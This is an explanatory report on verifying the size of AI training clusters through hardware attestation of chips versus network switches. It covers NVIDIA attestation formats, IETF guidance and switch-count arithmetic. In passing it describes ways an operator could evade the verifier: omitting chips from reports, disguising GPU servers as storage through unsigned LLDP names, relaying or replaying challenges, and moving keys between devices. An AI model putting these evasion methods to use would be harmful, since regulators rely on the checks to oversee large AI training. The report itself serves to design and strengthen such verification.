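# Whether attesting the network of an AI cluster is easier than attesting every AI chip

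## What a verifier wants to know, and the parts of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of processors, called AI chips or accelerators, that work together, most often to train a single AI model. The chips exchange data over the cluster's fabric, which consists of switches, cables and network cards. A regulator, an auditor or another state may want to know how large a cluster is and what its operator, the party that owns or runs it, does with it. This outside party, the verifier, can ask for attestation, which is a report on a device's identity and state, signed with a key in the device's hardware so that it can be checked remotely. The reports could come from every AI chip or from the switches that join the chips. There are usually fewer switches than chips, and each switch can report on the many devices connected to it, so attesting the network looks easier.

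An operator can submit only accurate reports and still understate how much computation a cluster performed. Suppose it trains a model on 15,000 chips and submits reports from 10,000 of them. Every report is genuine and every signature is valid, but a third of the cluster is missing. An omission of that size can matter legally, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 25 days, 10,000 chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay under the threshold, while 15,000 perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this kind of omission selective reporting. In their view, a verifier has to understand how a cluster was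 put together before it can treat any measurement of the training as complete. Regulators currently lack that knowledge. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

How a verifier could find the missing 5,000 chips depends on where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared chips may be in a data centre the verifier knows about or in a hidden one. In a known data centre, chips that take part in the declared training run need some connection to the declared chips, and a report on the network may expose it. A hidden site sends no reports, so the verifier would have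 to notice a link to it from a known site or rely on other sources, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Four claims, and what "easier" means for each

A verifier may want evidence about four things: which devices exist, what firmware they run, how they are connected, and what they compute. Whether the network is easier to attest than the chips depends on which of these the verifier is checking.

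A verifier first wants to know which chips exist, since selective reporting hides some of them. A chip's answer to a challenge shows that the chip is there, but even 10,000 answers don't show whether another 5,000 chips stayed silent. A switch can reveal more because it can list the devices plugged into its ports, including any the owner wants to hide. It can't detect anything beyond its ports, however, so the list omits devices that never connect to an attested switch.

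Attesting the network mostly can't replace attesting the chips when the verifier wants to know about firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. A switch's attestation report covers the switch's own firmware, not the chips', so the verifier needs a report from every chip to check a rule that depends on their firmware, such as one that requires a usage meter inside each chip.

The case for attesting the network is strongest when a verifier wants to know how chips are connected. A verifier who knows that 15,000 chips exist still has to learn whether they form one cluster or thirty unrelated ones. One switch can report on dozens of links at once.

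A verifier who wants to know about computation can learn more from the chips, which do the arithmetic, than from the switches, which see only the traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious goals. Compute accounting measures how much work a chip did. Workload classification tries to tell AI training from other work, and they note that switches as well as chips could supply measurements for it. Detailed verification checks properties of the model or the data, such as whether the training set contained material relevant to building weapons. For detailed verification, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each AI chip, which would issue verifiable receipts of what data the chip processed and how. The paper concedes that an operator might still pass off the results of outside computation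 as training data.

### One gradient, two networks

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In the common training scheme called data parallelism, several chips in the cluster each hold a copy of the model and work on different training examples. Each chip uses its examples to compute a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. The chips then average their gradients so that all copies change in the same way, and the cycle repeats.

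A small example cluster has two racks of eight chips, with a full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on every chip. At two bytes per number, each gradient takes up 16 gigabytes.

The averaging starts inside the rack. Each chip handles one eighth of the list, a slice of 2 gigabytes. It collects its seven neighbours' versions of that slice and adds the numbers up. It also sends each neighbour the slice that neighbour handles, 14 gigabytes in all. This traffic runs over the scale-up network, the very fast links that join the chips of one server or rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink, and in larger systems dedicated NVLink switches sit between the chips.

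Each chip now has the rack's total for its slice and needs the matching total from the other rack. The slice leaves the chip over PCIe, the standard connection between components of a server, and reaches a network card, or NIC. Many AI servers have one per chip. The card cuts the slice into packets and sends them down a cable to a leaf switch, which reads each packet's destination and forwards it. If the other rack is connected to a different leaf switch, the packets go up to a spine switch, which connects the leaf switches, and then down to the other rack's leaf switch. A network card in the other rack receives the packets and writes the numbers into the memory of the chip that needs them. The cards, cables and switches form the scale-out network, which usually follows one of two families of standards, InfiniBand or Ethernet. The chips add the two totals, and each then sends its finished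 slice to its seven neighbours over the scale-up links, another 14 gigabytes.

By the end, every chip has sent 28 gigabytes over the scale-up network and 2 gigabytes over the scale-out network. Real training runs also split a single model across many chips, and operators try to keep the heaviest of that traffic on the scale-up links. A verifier who watches only the scale-out switches therefore misses most of the data, but sees the traffic that lets the two racks work as one cluster.

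No single component in this chain has information about the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's main processor can detect its own PCIe and network interfaces but may have no information about the wider layout, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them. The leaf switch in the example connects directly to network cards, and the chips behind those cards must be inferred. The spine switch connects directly only to leaf switches. A map of the cluster therefore has to be assembled from many short lists of neighbouring devices, and it will have gaps wherever a switch cannot provide its list or a cable connects two servers directly.

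### How a device attests

Remote attestation is older than its use in AI governance. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes its core mechanism, in which a root of trust, such as a secret key in isolated memory, signs a measurement of the system so that a remote party can tell that the measurement is authentic. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the fullest general account. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues technical specifications for the internet. For a chip or a switch, the procedure would typically run as follows.

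1. The device holds a private key in its root of trust, a protected component that never releases the key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the private key can produce one.
2. When the device starts, code in read-only memory measures the next program before launching it. The measurement is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. That program measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. A corrupted program comes too late to alter its own fingerprint, because the layer below has already signed it or stored it out of reach.
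3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. Without it, an operator could save a good report, change the firmware, and play the old report back. The IETF architecture also provides for synchronised clocks and epoch identifiers as ways to show that a report is fresh.
4. The root of trust signs the measurements together with the nonce, and the device sends the result.
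5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints of firmware known to be good. These often come from the manufacturer too.

If everything matches, the verifier has good reason to believe that a genuine device started with known firmware and answered a moment ago. Trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas within a processor, extend the idea from firmware to the programs that users run. As MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains, the chip records what software runs, limits what that software can do, and signs a statement to that effect. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI.)

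Birkholz and colleagues allow such reports to contain configuration data and telemetry as well as fingerprints. A switch could in principle sign a list of its ports and neighbours, whether or not current products do. The signature would let a verifier confirm which device produced the list and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the list is correct. That depends on whether the firmware collects the information faithfully and whether the neighbours gave their real identities, and a neighbour without its own signing key can give a false one.

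The same document also describes a large router made up of many slots, each with its own attestation. One main slot collects the other slots' reports, adds evidence about the layout of the entire router, and sends everything to the verifier. An AI cluster resembles that router in some ways, but it has no obvious counterpart to the main slot. Its chips, cards and switches may come from different suppliers, and the operator decides how to wire them.

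### How hard the operator will try

Attestation began largely as a way to protect the owner or user of a device. Here the operator is the party that might cheat, and it has the hardware in its own building. How much this matters depends on what the operator would do to avoid the rules. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. O'Gara and colleagues quote the report's definitions.

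In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. An example is a cloud company that would exploit a loose definition of "cluster" but would not open a server to falsify a report. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums as long as they are not caught. Such an operator might lay an extra cable or extract a key from one device. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very heavily and do not care whether anyone finds out. An example is a state that has already decided to break an agreement.

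These settings call for different evidence. Tamper-evidence provides much of the protection against a covert attacker. CNAS suggests that hardware that shows lasting marks of interference could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Such marks don't deter an open attacker, so the mechanism itself has to withstand the attack. CNAS also warns that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. That warning applies to switches as much as to chips, since both are in the operator's racks.

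### An open question in the literature

Researchers have raised the choice between attesting chips and attesting the network but haven't settled it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists remote attestation as an unsolved problem for "disaggregated machines", whose components sit in separate boxes and work together over a network. Reuel and colleagues also want a way to verify which AI chips belong to the same cluster, partly because hardware-based checks on a workload typically assume that the verifier already knows which chips took part. They do not know how attestation would work across different kinds of device, and suggest Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open-source root-of-trust designs, as starting points.

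O'Gara and colleagues ask more directly which component should do the monitoring: the cluster's management software, its switches or its individual chips. They think management software may be the easiest option with a friendly operator, since it already shows operators much of a cluster's configuration. They doubt that a regulator could rely on it with an unfriendly one, because tampering might be easy and because clusters differ in layout and mix equipment from suppliers with different tools. Chips and switches can each monitor only a small part of the cluster. One remedy they consider is to encrypt all traffic that leaves a high-performance chip and control who receives the keys, which would shift much of the burden back to the chips. The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues set out include chip security features and devices that intercept traffic between chips, but not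 signed reports from switches.

Any of these arrangements would also have to allow for replacing units, because chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often, as O'Gara and colleagues note. A list of devices and links that was correct when the verifier collected it will soon include discarded parts, and the verifier will need some way to tell whether a new part is a replacement or an addition.

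## What a switch and a chip can sign today

Switches with their own signing keys are already on the market. NVIDIA documents one in detail, the switch tray that carries NVLink traffic between the AI chips in a GB200 NVL rack. The tray is part of the scale-up network, so it can't show how an operator has connected one rack to another. It does show what a current switch can sign about itself, little of which concerns its connections.

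### The GB200 switch tray

The tray is a small computer as well as a switch. Two NVSwitch chips forward traffic, and an ordinary processor runs the switch's operating system. A management controller handles monitoring and remote administration, and the board has an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists a signer for each of these parts and one more for the boot process.

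| Signer | What the signature covers | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the FPGA | The file that configures its circuits | SPDM |
| Root of trust for the processor | The processor's start-up firmware (UEFI) | SPDM |
| Root of trust for each of the two NVSwitch chips | The switch chip's firmware | SPDM |
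| TPM connected to the processor | The operating system's boot loaders and the UEFI settings | TPM quote |

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets one component of a machine request certificates and signed measurements from another. Each part that uses SPDM here has two flash memories for its firmware. The root of trust measures both, along with its own firmware, and signs the result. The certificates for the signing keys chain to NVIDIA's certificate authority.

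The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip with a set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and a new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A program that starts late in the boot process can add to a register but can't restore an earlier value, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence. When a challenge arrives, the TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, the verifier's random number. The signed result is called a quote.

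A verifier gets SPDM measurements through either the management controller or the switch's operating system, never directly from the signers. To use the controller, it logs in through a dedicated Ethernet port using Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and requests a list of the components that can attest. It then downloads a component's certificates and sends a request containing a nonce. The controller collects the signed measurements inside the tray as a background task, and the verifier downloads them when the task finishes. TPM quotes are available only through the operating system, over a separate pair of management ports.

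Both routes require a login, which in practice the operator would have to grant. The operator can't change a signed measurement without invalidating the signature, but it can refuse access or pass the request to a different tray, so the verifier has to check whose certificate comes back. The verifier should also supply its own nonce, because otherwise the report could be an old one. The nonce for SPDM measurements is optional on the operating system's interface, and the management controller generates one if the caller leaves it out.

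The documented measurements describe firmware, boot loaders and boot settings, but do not include a list of neighbouring devices. A tray in a working rack and an identical tray on a workbench with no data cables attached should produce the same firmware measurements.

Even the boot record is only partly checkable. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) describes eight registers but gives reference values for only two. One covers the core firmware and the other the secure-boot policy, which determines whose software the machine will start. The tray also measures its boot loaders, but NVIDIA supplies no reference values for them. A verifier could obtain these values by installing a known copy of the software on its own switch and recording the measurements. Otherwise, it can infer from the secure-boot policy that the boot software came from an approved source, but not which version is running.

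NVIDIA's software has data on how its devices are connected, but that data is not part of the signed measurements. The company's driver notes mention an interface to the fabric-management software that returns details of GPUs, switches and the nodes that contain them. Attestation and connection data are also separate in the scale-out network, where a map of the cluster would have to come from. In the June 2026 manual for NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, the *Attestation* chapter covers only the TPM, and the discovery of neighbouring devices is in a different chapter.

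### What the IETF's guidance covers

This gap extends beyond one manufacturer. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024; RFC 9683) describes how routers, switches and firewalls can attest, using the IETF's general attestation architecture. Staff at Juniper Networks, Cisco and the US National Security Agency wrote it. The RFC is informational, so manufacturers don't have to follow it to comply with an internet standard.

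The procedure establishes which device is answering and whether it started with authentic software. Manufacturers have to ship each device with two certificates that contain its serial number. One is for an identity key, which shows that the verifier has reached the right device, and the other is for an attestation key, which signs the TPM quotes. Because both certificates carry the same serial number, a compromised switch can't present its own identity and pass off a healthy switch's quote as its own.

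Fedorkow and colleagues name three kinds of things a device can measure: code, credentials and configuration (stored settings that affect security, such as those an administrator might change). They explicitly leave out connectivity and geographic location. Their scope also excludes continuous attestation of a running system and devices that a customer assembles from several suppliers' hardware and software.

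They do suggest that verifying a switch makes its other statements more credible, provided some other mechanism attests them. A topology report could be one such statement, but the guidance provides only a basis for it, not the report itself.

### From a firmware report to a topology report

Suppose a cable connects port 12 of a leaf switch to a network card in one of the racks. The switch's port table records that the port is active, along with any information the switch has collected about the device at the other end. For a verifier to rely on that entry, three things would have to happen that current documentation does not provide for.

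1. **Known software reads the table.** The boot process has to measure the operating system and the program that collects the port data, and the verifier needs reference values for both. A TPM will extend a register with any value that software gives it. If the operator has replaced the program, the TPM will sign a quote over an invented table as readily as over a real one.
2. **The switch hashes the table and signs it in answer to a fresh challenge.** The attestation key that Fedorkow and colleagues require can sign quotes and nothing else, which stops malicious software from using it to sign a forged quote. The program would therefore extend a register with a hash of the table, request a quote, and send the table along so that the verifier can recompute the hash.
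3. **The device at the far end proves its identity.** Otherwise the signature covers an accurate copy of an unverified name.

Freshness in the second step is harder than it looks. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that their procedure makes no direct link between the moment of an event and the moment of its attestation. If the switch recorded its table on Monday and the operator added cables on Tuesday, a quote on Wednesday would combine a new nonce with Monday's table. The program has to read the ports again after each challenge and include the nonce in what it hashes:

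measurement = H(port table ‖ nonce)

The nonce then rules out a hash computed before the challenge. But the verifier still has to rely on the program to read the ports again, which leads back to the first step.

The table would probably need its own register. To check a register, the verifier needs every log entry that went into it, and Fedorkow and colleagues suggest keeping rare, important events apart from frequent, routine ones. Links in a large cluster change as parts fail, and each change would otherwise add an entry to the record of the boot software.

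These steps need no new cryptography, and a switch with a TPM and a port table already has most of the necessary hardware. The manufacturer's software team could probably handle the first two steps, but the third involves the device at the other end of the cable.

### Who is at the other end of the cable

Ethernet switches commonly learn about their neighbours through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each device regularly sends its neighbour a short message containing identifiers for itself and the port, and often a name, which the receiver stores. The basic protocol doesn't sign these messages, and an administrator can change a machine's name with a single command. InfiniBand management software collects hardware identifiers instead, but the neighbouring device's firmware supplies those too.

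An operator could therefore hide 5,000 chips by putting eight in each server and naming the servers "storage-0001" to "storage-0625". The switches would correctly record and sign the names the servers reported. The verifier would have good evidence of those names but would still know of only 10,000 chips.

Authenticated links require a device to prove its identity instead of just reporting a name. The necessary standards exist for Ethernet, and Fedorkow and colleagues refer to all of them. IEEE 802.1AR defines the device certificate, which ties a key to a manufacturer and a particular unit. With 802.1X, a switch can keep a port closed to ordinary traffic until the device on it has identified itself, for example by signing a challenge with the key in its certificate. MACsec (802.1AE) then adds a cryptographic check to every frame on the cable. If the operator later unplugged the approved card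 and connected another machine, that machine would lack the session key and the switch would discard its traffic. An InfiniBand fabric would need an equivalent.

Two neighbouring devices can also check each other's software. Fedorkow and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which each device challenges the other and the evidence travels inside 802.1X or LLDP messages. Each device would have to carry its own signed reference values and a policy for evaluating every type of neighbour it might connect to. They leave the details for other documents.

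Many of the devices at the far end of a switch's cables already have a suitable identity. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM attestation for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards and for BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. In NVIDIA's arrangement, however, the machine that contains the card checks it. The switch isn't involved, so the check adds nothing to its port table. The list includes one switch chip, for sixth-generation NVLink, and none for InfiniBand or Ethernet.

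Fedorkow and colleagues allow owners to install their own certificates alongside the manufacturer's. That suits a company keeping track of its equipment, but an operator set on cheating could issue a certificate to any device. An outside verifier would have to insist on the manufacturer's certificate, so it matters who controls the manufacturer's keys. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn that if someone with physical access moves a TPM with a genuine identity into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original.

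Authenticated links make it much harder to give a device a false identity, but even a perfect proof of identity covers only the device at the other end of the link. A server with a genuine, certified network card can pass traffic on to other machines through a second card, and the switch would detect only one approved neighbour.

### What a GPU's report contains

A chip's report is broadly similar to a switch's. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the company's verification software records after checking a signed report from a GPU. Version 3.0 of the format has 31 entries for each GPU. Most are results of the check: whether the certificates are valid and unrevoked, whether reference values were available for the driver and the card's firmware, whether the measurements match them, and whether the nonce is the one the verifier sent. The rest describe the chip, including its model and unique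 identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether its debugging functions are enabled.

No entry identifies the program that ran, the model it trained or the data it used, or records how many operations the chip performed or how long it was busy. A chip that has spent a month training a large language model can produce the same claims as one that has been idle all month, apart from identifiers and nonces. NVIDIA describes the purpose of attestation as proving that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

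Evidence about the job has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly the server's main processor. NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide requires GPU attestation to run in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that the main processor creates. If the software inside it included the training program, the processor's report could identify the program, and the GPU's report would show that a genuine chip did the arithmetic. The system would have to be designed from the start to produce both reports.

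The guide also requires an H100 or later chip, a compatible driver, and a product version that permits confidential computing. For the H100 and H200, NVIDIA specifies certain AMD or Intel processors with their makers' isolation technology. An older or cheaper cluster may therefore be unable to attest its chips.

Confidential mode has also restricted what the chips can do. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), in August 2025 it was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write data straight into a chip's memory, as the network cards did in the gradient exchange between two racks. Without this feature, gradients for another server have to go through the main processor's memory. An operator using thousands of chips in one training run would therefore have had a strong commercial reason to leave the mode off, even with nothing to hide.

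NVIDIA has since begun to offer attestation as part of routine fleet management. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses a program on each server to send health data and an inventory to the cloud, and checks the integrity of GPUs through the company's remote attestation service. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* says that attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service could make it much easier to collect reports from every chip, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting, because the operator chooses which servers run the program.

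One entry in the claims does concern topology. Version 3.0 can include a list of identifiers for the NVSwitch chips to which a GPU connects. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has two matching entries, one for the switch chip's own identifier and one for the GPUs attached to it, and NVIDIA's tools can compare the GPU's claims with the switch's. These entries are all optional, and version 2.0 had none of them. The switch chip in the documentation is the LS10, from the same generation as the H100.

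This is the closest thing to an attested neighbour list in NVIDIA's documentation, but it covers only a single server with eight GPUs and four switch chips. The manufacturer has fixed that layout, and the verifier could look it up. The lists help detect a missing or substituted part, but they don't include the network cards, the leaf switches or any other server.

### How many chips one attestation can cover

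By August 2025, NVIDIA supported a confidential computing mode called HGX Protected PCIe for eight Hopper GPUs at a time. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100.) Release notes from June 2024 already list the mode's limitations (NVIDIA, 2024). Ansari was therefore out of date in writing, in April 2026, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support workloads on several GPUs. The statement came from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, who also reported that NVIDIA had suggested adding such support in its next generation.

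Ansari's underlying concern holds up better. Frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, but the eight-GPU mode covers only one server. The mode assigns all eight GPUs and four switch chips to a single confidential virtual machine, and the only layout NVIDIA supported in August 2025 was its air-cooled eight-GPU system. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switch chips, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted to gain speed.

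The newer Blackwell generation caught up in stages. In August 2025, the B200 could attest only as a single GPU in its own virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* now lists a multi-GPU mode for it. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one reply explains that Blackwell has dedicated circuits to encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, and a user confirms that eight B200s work together in this way with a later driver. Support for the B300 followed in version 1.1.0 of NVIDIA's software for confidential containers, according to the *Release Notes*. The notes for version 1.0.0 require all the GPUs in a multi-GPU group to be assigned to one virtual machine.

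Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the boundary to a rack. VentureBeat reported from the January 2026 announcement that the NVL72 version encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the whole NVLink fabric. Vera Rubin was in production by June, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

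How a verifier should treat a rack as one system is still under discussion. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a conference talk for June on attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitch chips together. In their summary, they mention a solution for several nodes and list difficulties including inconsistent implementations, missing policy standards and binding separate components into one trusted system. Without such binding, an operator could relay a challenge to a part in another rack, or substitute one part for another, and every signature would still be valid.

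Other companies' services don't yet remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can combine evidence from a confidential virtual machine with evidence from NVIDIA GPUs, and it accepts several GPUs in a batch. It checks the processor's evidence itself but sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. A batch also shows only that several genuine chips responded, not how they are connected or whether they work on the same job.

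For the example cluster of 10,000 declared chips, an eight-GPU boundary requires 1,250 separate attestations and a 72-GPU boundary requires 139. A computer can manage either number. The larger boundary leaves fewer groups of GPUs to attest, but it doesn't show how those groups are connected.

### Which device is nearer

For connections inside one server, the chip and the switch are about equally close to producing a usable topology report. On Hopper systems, chips and switches connected by NVLink can already list each other, and the rack-scale products may extend this to 72 chips.

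Between racks, the switch is clearly closer than the chip to being able to attest the network. An InfiniBand or Ethernet switch needs a list of its active ports to operate, and models with a TPM can already sign evidence of how they started. The manufacturer would have to extend the measurements to the software that reads the ports, publish reference values for that software, and have the switch sign the port list. A chip cannot directly observe the scale-out network. Its report would first have to identify the network card that serves it, and the card would then have to report which switch is at the other end of its cable. This adds a link to prove and a device to trust for every chip.

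The switch's advantage shrinks when the verifier wants to be certain what the switch's neighbours are, rather than just have a list of them. Even a certified list from a leaf switch would cover only the network cards, so the verifier would need evidence from inside the server to identify the chips behind them.

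## How many switches there are for each chip, and what the smaller number saves

The saving from attesting switches instead of chips depends on how many ports each switch has and how many layers of switches the cluster needs. It is easiest to calculate for a non-blocking network, in which all the chips can send at full speed at once. In such a network, every switch below the top layer needs as much capacity going up as going down.

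### Counting the switches

Suppose every switch has k ports and every chip has one network card with one port. In a network with two layers, or tiers, each leaf switch uses k/2 ports for chips and k/2 for spine switches. A spine switch has k ports, so it can reach at most k leaf switches. The largest possible network has k leaf switches with k/2 chips on each:

chips = k × k/2 = k²/2

The leaf switches have k²/2 uplinks in total, enough to fill the ports of k/2 spine switches:

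switches = k + k/2 = 3k/2

That makes k/3 chips per switch.

A larger cluster needs a third tier. It consists of k groups, each with k/2 leaf switches, k/2 middle switches and k²/4 chips. Another k²/4 switches at the top join the groups, with one port for each group:

chips = k × k²/4 = k³/4

switches = k × k + k²/4 = 5k²/4

A third tier lowers the ratio from k/3 to k/5 chips per switch. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) uses the same three-tier formulas to compare the cost of different networks. The 3 and the 5 are the numbers of switch ports each chip takes up. With two tiers, each chip takes up one downward-facing and one upward-facing port on a leaf switch, plus one port on a spine switch. A third tier adds two more ports.

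| Ports per switch (k) | Tiers | Chips | Switches | Chips per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 96 | 21 |
| 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 5,120 | 13 |
| 144 | 2 | 10,368 | 216 | 48 |
| 512, in four planes | 2 | 131,072 | 3,072 | 43 |
| 512, in eight planes | 2 | 131,072 | 6,144 | 21 |

These are standard sizes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes the hardware behind a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the same totals for 64-port switches. NVIDIA gives 10,368 network cards as the two-tier limit for its 144-port InfiniBand switches. The example cluster's 10,000 declared chips would need about 210 of those switches. Connecting all 15,000 chips would exceed the two-tier limit, and a non-blocking network with a third tier would need about 520 switches.

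The last two rows describe multi-plane networks. Each network card divides its bandwidth among several slower ports, each connected to a separate network called a plane. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a card that splits 800 gigabits per second into four ports of 200. The switches split their ports to match. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) assumes a switch that can run as 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 512 ports at 200.

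Splitting each port four ways lets a switch serve four times as many chips, but the cluster also needs four planes, so the ratio of chips to switches stays at k/3, where k is still the number of ports at full speed. Two tiers can now connect 16 times as many chips, so the operator avoids a third tier, which would lower the ratio to k/5. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft use such networks in their largest training clusters. It calculates that an eight-plane network with two tiers needs three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier one.

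### What operators build

Operators often depart from the non-blocking design, usually to save money. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has about 24,000 AI chips according to NVIDIA. *Jupiter State Of Matters* (von St. Vieth, 2025) lists 867 switches and 25,400 endpoints. It marks some figures as preliminary, but The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer* gives the same two numbers. JUPITER therefore has about 28 chips per switch, while the formulas would give 21 or 13 for its 64-port switches. Splitter cables explain part of the difference, since they let two chips share one switch port at half speed.

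Meta uses fewer switches at the top of its network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a three-tier design in which the links between large zones have 1/2.8 of the capacity that full-speed traffic would need. If the lower tiers are non-blocking, each chip uses about 3.7 switch ports instead of 5, and the network needs about a quarter fewer switches.

An older DeepSeek cluster had many more chips per switch. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes 10,000 chips on 122 switches, or 82 per switch, even though each switch had only 40 ports. Each server had one network port, which its eight GPUs shared. A verifier would have few switches to attest there, but each port would carry traffic for eight chips.

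The advantage of having fewer switches than chips disappears in a torus, a common design in which each node connects directly to a few neighbours. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* counts as many switches as nodes in a torus. The advantage therefore applies to leaf-spine networks and similar designs, where the examples given here have 13 to 82 chips per switch. Even so, the largest clusters have a lot of switches. Araujo and colleagues mention many thousands in each supercomputer.

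### Devices outside the count

These ratios cover only the scale-out network. The scale-up network inside each server or rack has its own switches, and far more of them per chip. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for attesting an eight-GPU Hopper server specifies four NVSwitch chips, one for every two GPUs. If a 72-GPU rack has nine of NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays, it contains 18 NVSwitch chips, one for every four GPUs. With six signing keys per tray, the nine trays hold 54 keys.

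Many clusters have at least as many network cards as chips. Each of DeepSeek's servers has eight GPUs and nine network cards, eight for the training network and one for storage. A cluster of 10,000 chips built from such servers, with 144-port scale-out switches, would contain roughly the following devices.

| Device | Number |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 10,000 |
| Scale-out switches | 210 |
| NVSwitch chips | 5,000 |
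| Network cards | 11,250 |

A verifier who only wants to know how the servers are connected can concentrate on the 210 scale-out switches, but one who wants proof of what is at the other end of each cable also depends on the network cards. With authenticated links, the switches could check the cards' certificates themselves, and the verifier would still receive only 210 reports. But every card would need a protected key and trustworthy firmware, which would raise the number of devices to secure from 210 to more than 11,000.

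### Which costs fall with the number of devices

Checking signatures takes little computing time for either chips or switches. With NVIDIA's tool, one command collects the evidence from a server's eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips and checks it, using reference values and certificate data from online services. An ordinary computer should be able to check the signatures on all 10,000 reports within minutes, so reducing the number to 210 saves almost no time.

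The work of maintaining firmware reference values depends mainly on how much the devices and their firmware vary. Ten thousand identical GPUs running the same firmware need one set of values, while a few hundred switches may need several because operators mix suppliers. One of the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe contains both NVIDIA and Broadcom switch chips, and their routing method had to work on three switch operating systems. NVIDIA's published reference values also cover only part of what its GB200 switch tray measures at start-up. Maintaining reference values could well take more work for switches than for chips.

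Having fewer switches than chips saves the most in physical inspection. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through records kept on the chips. Like CNAS, Shavit doubts that a chip's protections can withstand a well-resourced operator with physical access. However, most physical attacks damage the chip, and an inspector could find the damage. The inspector would also check the serial number and read the chip's records, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.

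Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take up to ten years of one inspector's time, while 210 switches would take about 11 weeks, provided a switch takes no longer than a chip. Seals and other tamper protection also cost money for each device, so having fewer devices to protect saves money too.

However, inspecting a switch can interrupt more work than inspecting a server. Removing a server stops eight chips, but removing a leaf switch from a single-plane network with 144-port switches disconnects 72. Multi-plane networks reduce the disruption. When Araujo and colleagues disabled a leaf switch in a test on an eight-plane cluster, the affected connection lost about an eighth of its bandwidth. They also had to reboot spine switches during a training job on 75,000 GPUs. In the case they describe in detail, the job slowed briefly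 when the switch failed, but the reboot didn't affect the training. Inspectors could probably examine spine switches in such a cluster without stopping the training.

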